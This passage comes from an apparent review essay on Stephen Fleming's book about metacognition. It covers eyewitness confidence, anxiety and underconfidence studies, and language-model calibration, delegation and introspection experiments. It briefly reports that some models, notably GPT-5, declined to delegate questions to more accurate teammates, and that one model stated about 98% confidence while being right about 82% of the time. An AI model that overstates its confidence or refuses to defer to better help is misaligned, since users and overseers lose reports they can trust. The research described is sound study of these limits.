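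Juries face a similar problem with witnesses, except that they can't check how reliable a witness usually is. According to a summary on Goodreads, the book describes the case of Donte Booker, who was sentenced to 25 years for sexual assault after the victim confidently picked him out of a line-up. DNA evidence cleared him in 2005. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to 70% of proven wrongful convictions in the United States, according to an estimate the summary cites from the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people.

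This is good evidence that confident witnesses can be wrong and that juries sometimes believe them. It doesn't show how often confident witnesses are wrong, because the 70% figure covers only convictions later found to be mistaken. To know how much weight a jury should give to confidence, we would also need to know how often equally confident witnesses were right. The feedback experiments do suggest that a witness who hears that she picked the right man may sound surer in court than her memory justifies, if feedback can change people's confidence without making them more accurate.

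Listeners' trust in confident people also helps to explain the book's view of leadership. In the BrainFacts interview, Fleming said that people tend to like those who are a little overconfident and want them in charge, because they seem decisive. He hypothesizes that a slightly overconfident leader who can still tell when she is badly wrong has a powerful combination of traits. The two traits can coexist, because bias and sensitivity can vary separately, but evidence that overconfident people do well socially isn't evidence that they lead well. Fleming also worries about people without self-awareness bluffing their way into power. Voters would find it hard to distinguish them from self-aware leaders, since both would sound confident.

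### Anxiety and underconfidence

Fleming's more recent work deals with the opposite problem. Many people with symptoms of anxiety or depression underestimate their performance even when they do as well as everyone else, and it is puzzling that experience doesn't correct them. Katyal, Huys and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence*, using a computer game about harvesting fruit. Players decided which of two kinds of berry was more common, or which fruit they had just seen. They rated their confidence after each answer, and after each block of trials they estimated how well they had done overall.

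Normally, the surer people were of their individual answers, the higher their overall estimate. In people with more symptoms, moments of high confidence raised it less. The researchers found this in a first sample of 230 people and again in a second of 278, for which they had registered their predictions in advance. But when the game gave players feedback mostly on their right answers, their overall estimates rose, and symptoms made no detectable difference to the size of the rise.

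This result is more useful than the dogmatism finding because it suggests telling underconfident people when they get things right. That might only help so much, though. Players who mostly heard about their mistakes later described themselves more negatively, but players who mostly heard about their successes did not become more positive about themselves. Katyal and colleagues also recruited from the general population, so they don't know whether the results would hold for people with a clinical diagnosis.

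The evidence on delay is weaker. Fleming told BrainFacts that anxious people become even more underconfident if researchers wait a few seconds before asking how sure they are. He advised people prone to this not to dwell on a choice once they have made it. His claim appears to be based on Katyal and Fleming's *Gender and anxiety reveal distinct computational sources of underconfidence* (2026), which pooled data on 1,447 people from four existing datasets, two of them from the fruit-game research. The gap in confidence between more and less anxious people was larger among those who took longer to give their ratings.

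In Katyal and Fleming's model, the evidence that anxious people gather after a choice is biased against that choice, so their confidence falls as they reflect. But the volunteers decided for themselves how long to take, so reflection may have made the anxious ones less confident, or those who already felt unsure may have taken longer to settle on a rating. The effect was also significant in only two of the four datasets when the researchers analysed them separately. To support Fleming's advice, researchers would need to assign people at random to answer immediately or wait.

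Gender showed the opposite pattern. Women were less confident than men on average, but the gap shrank among people who took longer. Katyal and Fleming suggest that women might benefit from more time to evaluate themselves and anxious people from less, though these suggestions conflict for anxious women.

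## What the book claims about machines, and how the claims stand now

Fleming bases his view of machines on his theory that human self-awareness grows out of simpler monitoring. If that is right, engineers could also start with the simpler monitoring. John Murray Press, the book's British publisher, called AI's lack of self-awareness its flaw. Fleming made a narrower criticism in a talk reported by the Harvard Gazette. He had been working with roboticists, and said that robots tend to be overconfident in new situations, which nobody would want in a self-driving car.

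The remedy is to give machines the building blocks of metacognition that infants and some animals have. Pecchinenda describes attempts to build machines that can estimate, before making a decision, whether they are likely to be right. *Introspective Perception* (2016) describes one such system, which predicts when a robot's vision will fail. The reasoning is that even when a robot cannot interpret an image correctly, it may be possible to predict that the image will be difficult.

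Fleming also suggests that robots could one day use abstract beliefs about their own abilities. A traveller who has never used a city's metro still expects ticket machines and barriers, because she knows how metros generally work. Similarly, her beliefs about her own talents help her guess whether she will pick up a new language easily. In a passage that Pecchinenda quotes, Fleming writes that a robot with such beliefs could look for tasks that suit it. Pecchinenda thinks it absurd to expect machines to have human-like self-awareness.

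### A car that shows how sure it is

Fleming suggests that designers could build self-awareness into machines, but people who rely on it might become worse at monitoring themselves. Alternatively, designers could build machines that show how uncertain they are, so that people keep the final judgement. Fleming admits that such worries are old. In a passage that Max quotes on Goodreads, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who feared that writing would ruin people's memories.

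The main example is a self-driving car whose dashboard changes colour with the car's confidence. In David Wineberg's account, the car might have to choose between killing a dog and hitting another vehicle, and the driver would know from the colour when to take over. The display is poorly suited to such an emergency because the driver would have only a moment to notice the colour, work out what was wrong and act. A warning would help more if it came minutes earlier, for example as the car approached thick fog.

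The two options also overlap, because a car can't show its confidence unless something in it estimates how likely it is to be right, and that is already a simple form of metacognition. The options differ mainly in who acts on the estimate.

Fleming still worries about what people will hand over to machines. In ZME Science's *Two neuroscientists explain what you probably get wrong about AI*, he said AI can help people structure their thinking, but using it mindlessly might weaken their critical thinking. Nobody knows yet whether mindless use has that effect. His lab has also found that people judge an AI more competent than a human, and trust it more, even when they see both perform identically. A dashboard that overstated the car's confidence would add to this excess trust.

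Several Goodreads reviewers disliked the chapter on AI. Max found it shallow, and another reader called its ideas about metacognition emerging in AI wishful thinking. A data scientist said that much of the chapter was wrong and that it ignored most methods for explaining models, such as those that estimate which parts of an image led a system to label it a dog. The charge of error is hard to judge because the reviewer did not say which statements were wrong. As for the omission, explaining an answer is a different task from estimating whether it is right, since an engineer could know which pixels a self-driving car had used and still not know whether its output was reliable in fog.

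Much better evidence now comes from language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can produce numerical confidence ratings, and researchers can examine and alter their internal activity.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, reviewed earlier evidence on calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often answers are right. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was overconfident on multiple-choice questions, as people often are, though larger models tended to be better calibrated. Training may be part of the cause, because developers tune models towards the answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer answers that don't express doubt.

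In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues tested 15 newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The models gave each answer with a probability that it was right. The researchers calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between that probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). This reverses the scoring rule in Fleming's training study, so lower scores are better. Someone who guessed at random and always said 25% would score 0.1875 on average.

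Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103 each. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. But five models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Overconfidence can produce a poor score even when most answers are right. A model that is right 70% of the time but assigns 100% confidence to every answer would score 0.30.

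The comparison with the volunteer overstates the best models' self-knowledge, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating that figure for every question. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by doing the same. By varying confidence from question to question, the volunteer cut that score by about half, while Gemini cut its own by only a little over a quarter. One volunteer can't represent people in general, but these results show that similar Brier scores don't mean equal self-knowledge.

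Overconfidence now varies widely between models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, whether or not the evidence it needed was buried. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, and became mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. With buried evidence, GPT-5.6-sol gave 118 answers with at least 90% confidence, and 22 of them were wrong, though Fleming's dashboard light would have been green for all 22.

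### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Calibration alone doesn't show which answers to trust. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, compares two models. The first is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence. The second is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The first is perfectly calibrated, but only the second's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, even though that confidence is too high on average.

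A common measure of this separation is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Uninformative ratings score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1. GPT-3.5 scored 0.78 in the data that Steyvers and Peters present. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 scored 0.92 on 108 forced choices, while the smaller GPT-5-nano scored 0.64. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, so its score could not be calculated. As models improve, researchers will need harder questions to measure their metacognition.

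Researchers can also measure a model's confidence without asking for it. A language model calculates a probability for each fragment of text it might produce next, and Cacioli used these probabilities to score the answers of four small models over 224,000 trials. The probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.76 to 0.85. Cacioli had first tried the efficiency ratio, meta-d'/d', but it requires a two-way choice, which open-ended questions don't provide. An early finding that less accurate models had more informative confidence also did not hold up, because the marking software had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

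According to Steyvers and Peters, these underlying probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. This looks like Fleming's distinction between implicit and explicit metacognition, because the system contains useful information that its reports only partly convey. Training can improve the separation, as it can in people. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), training brought models of several sizes to about 0.75.

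A better test of whether a model can use such information is to have the model act on it. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this idea from research on animals. In the Delegate Game, a model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose record it had seen. A model with access to its own confidence should delegate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions, and controlled statistically for clues such as topic and question length.

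Many models delegated more of the questions they had previously got wrong, but the relationship was weak. The highest correlation, across 17 models and four sets of questions, was 0.3. The highest was nearly 0.5 when Ackerman used the models' earlier uncertainty instead of their mistakes. The models' guesses about how many educated people would know the answer, combined with other surface clues, often predicted their choices at least as well. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the team's better member alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

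OpenAI's models, especially GPT-5, were reluctant to delegate even to highly accurate teammates. This is relevant to Fleming's hope for robots with abstract beliefs about their abilities. A robot choosing tasks that suit it would have to recognise when something else could do the job better, and these models often failed to act on clear evidence that a teammate could.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tested whether models could anticipate their own answers. Ackerman showed a model a question again, told it that its earlier answer was wrong, and asked it to choose a different one without showing it that earlier answer. On comparison trials, Ackerman told the model that its response had been lost. The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, random guessing, picking implausible options or adding noise could not explain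 the changes on either of two question sets. But models were more likely to change answers they had been unsure of, whereas a person who could predict their earlier answer would change it no matter how sure they had been. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues also found in 2025 that low initial confidence predicted a change of answer.

### Whether reports depend on internal states

Even a model that delegates well might only be judging how hard a question looks, or drawing on what people have written about their own doubts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model's reports about itself depend on its internal activity by altering that activity and checking whether the reports changed. Lindsey recorded the activity that a word such as "bread" produced and subtracted the average activity for other words to get a pattern representing bread.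 Lindsey then told the model that a thought might be injected, added the pattern on some trials, and asked whether the model had detected an injected thought.

With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept on about 20% of trials. It had to report the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own reply. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The patterns also did not make it say yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making it more agreeable.

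In one failed trial with "ocean", the model answered that it detected nothing, then wrote that the ocean was calm. Like the volunteers who corrected a cursor without noticing, the model was influenced by something it did not report.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had intended it. The model normally called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for that word into the model's activity before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as its own. Its claim of intention therefore depended on its internal state, although Lindsey had planted that intention.

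Other researchers have reproduced the detection result in models whose internals anyone can inspect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found it in Qwen-32B and two larger models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced it to two groups of components. One group makes the model answer "no" unless the other, which responds to many injected patterns, suppresses it. Before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, one model reported injections about as often when there were none (42%) as when there were (roughly 40%). The ability to tell the difference emerged when developers trained models on pairs of better and worse replies. Weakening a model's trained tendency to refuse requests made it detect many more injections, with somewhat more false alarms, so part of its poor performance was a bias towards saying no.

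What the models detect is less clear. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models could notice an anomaly but fail to identify it, and often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that detection can be accurate but questions whether it involves any representation of the model's own state. A model might only be sensitive to irregularities and report them. In support of this suspicion, *Latent Introspection* cites models that could not reliably tell an injection from a matching change to their input.

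*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) strengthens the case for a causal link. The researchers kept the visible text the same while varying where they injected a pattern, and they identified components that influenced whether the model reported an injection and which position it named. Because the text didn't change, the model couldn't have inferred those reports from it. The reports could still come from an internal alarm that responds to irregularities without representing them as thoughts.

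A related dispute is whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. A model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than other models' probabilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that, during training, accurate self-reports emerged long after good decisions. Children's explicit self-knowledge also develops late, though the causes may be quite different.

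This evidence could reflect limited but real self-monitoring, or inference from the question and from human writing. Inference could explain much of the evidence on calibration and part of the models' success at delegating. It can't explain the results of the injection experiments, because the text was the same with and without an injection. Those experiments support self-monitoring, but of a kind closer to error detection, one of Fleming's building blocks, than to a person describing her thoughts.

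Fleming is sympathetic to Ryle, so he should be cautious about requiring privileged access for metacognition. On Ryle's view, a model could have metacognition even if it judged its own answers in exactly the same way as another model's.

### Monitoring and consciousness

Even reliable self-monitoring would not show that a machine is conscious. People monitor many things without awareness, such as when they adjust their posture on an escalator. Lindsey explicitly leaves open the question of subjective experience.

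With Butlin, Long and others, Fleming co-wrote *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which lists indicators of consciousness drawn from scientific theories. One indicator is metacognitive monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptions from noise. It comes from higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. If those theories are wrong, the indicator may be weak evidence of consciousness. A 2025 successor, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, uses such indicators to adjust the probability that a system is conscious, so no single indicator is decisive.

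Most of the evidence from language models fits this indicator poorly. The indicator concerns whether a perception reflects the world, which is different from confidence that a trivia answer is right. Lindsey came closer by injecting an unrelated concept while models read a sentence. The models could often name the concept and still copy out the sentence correctly, which suggests some ability to tell an internal signal from an external one. But Peters, another author of the 2023 report, argues that current language models imitate some features of metacognitive reasoning and still fail at core forms of it, according to PRISM's *Megan Peters*.

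Ackerman cites surveys in which 20% to 30% of respondents believed that language models were already sentient. A model's fluent description of its feelings is weak evidence that it is sentient, because the model has learned from many people's descriptions of their own feelings.
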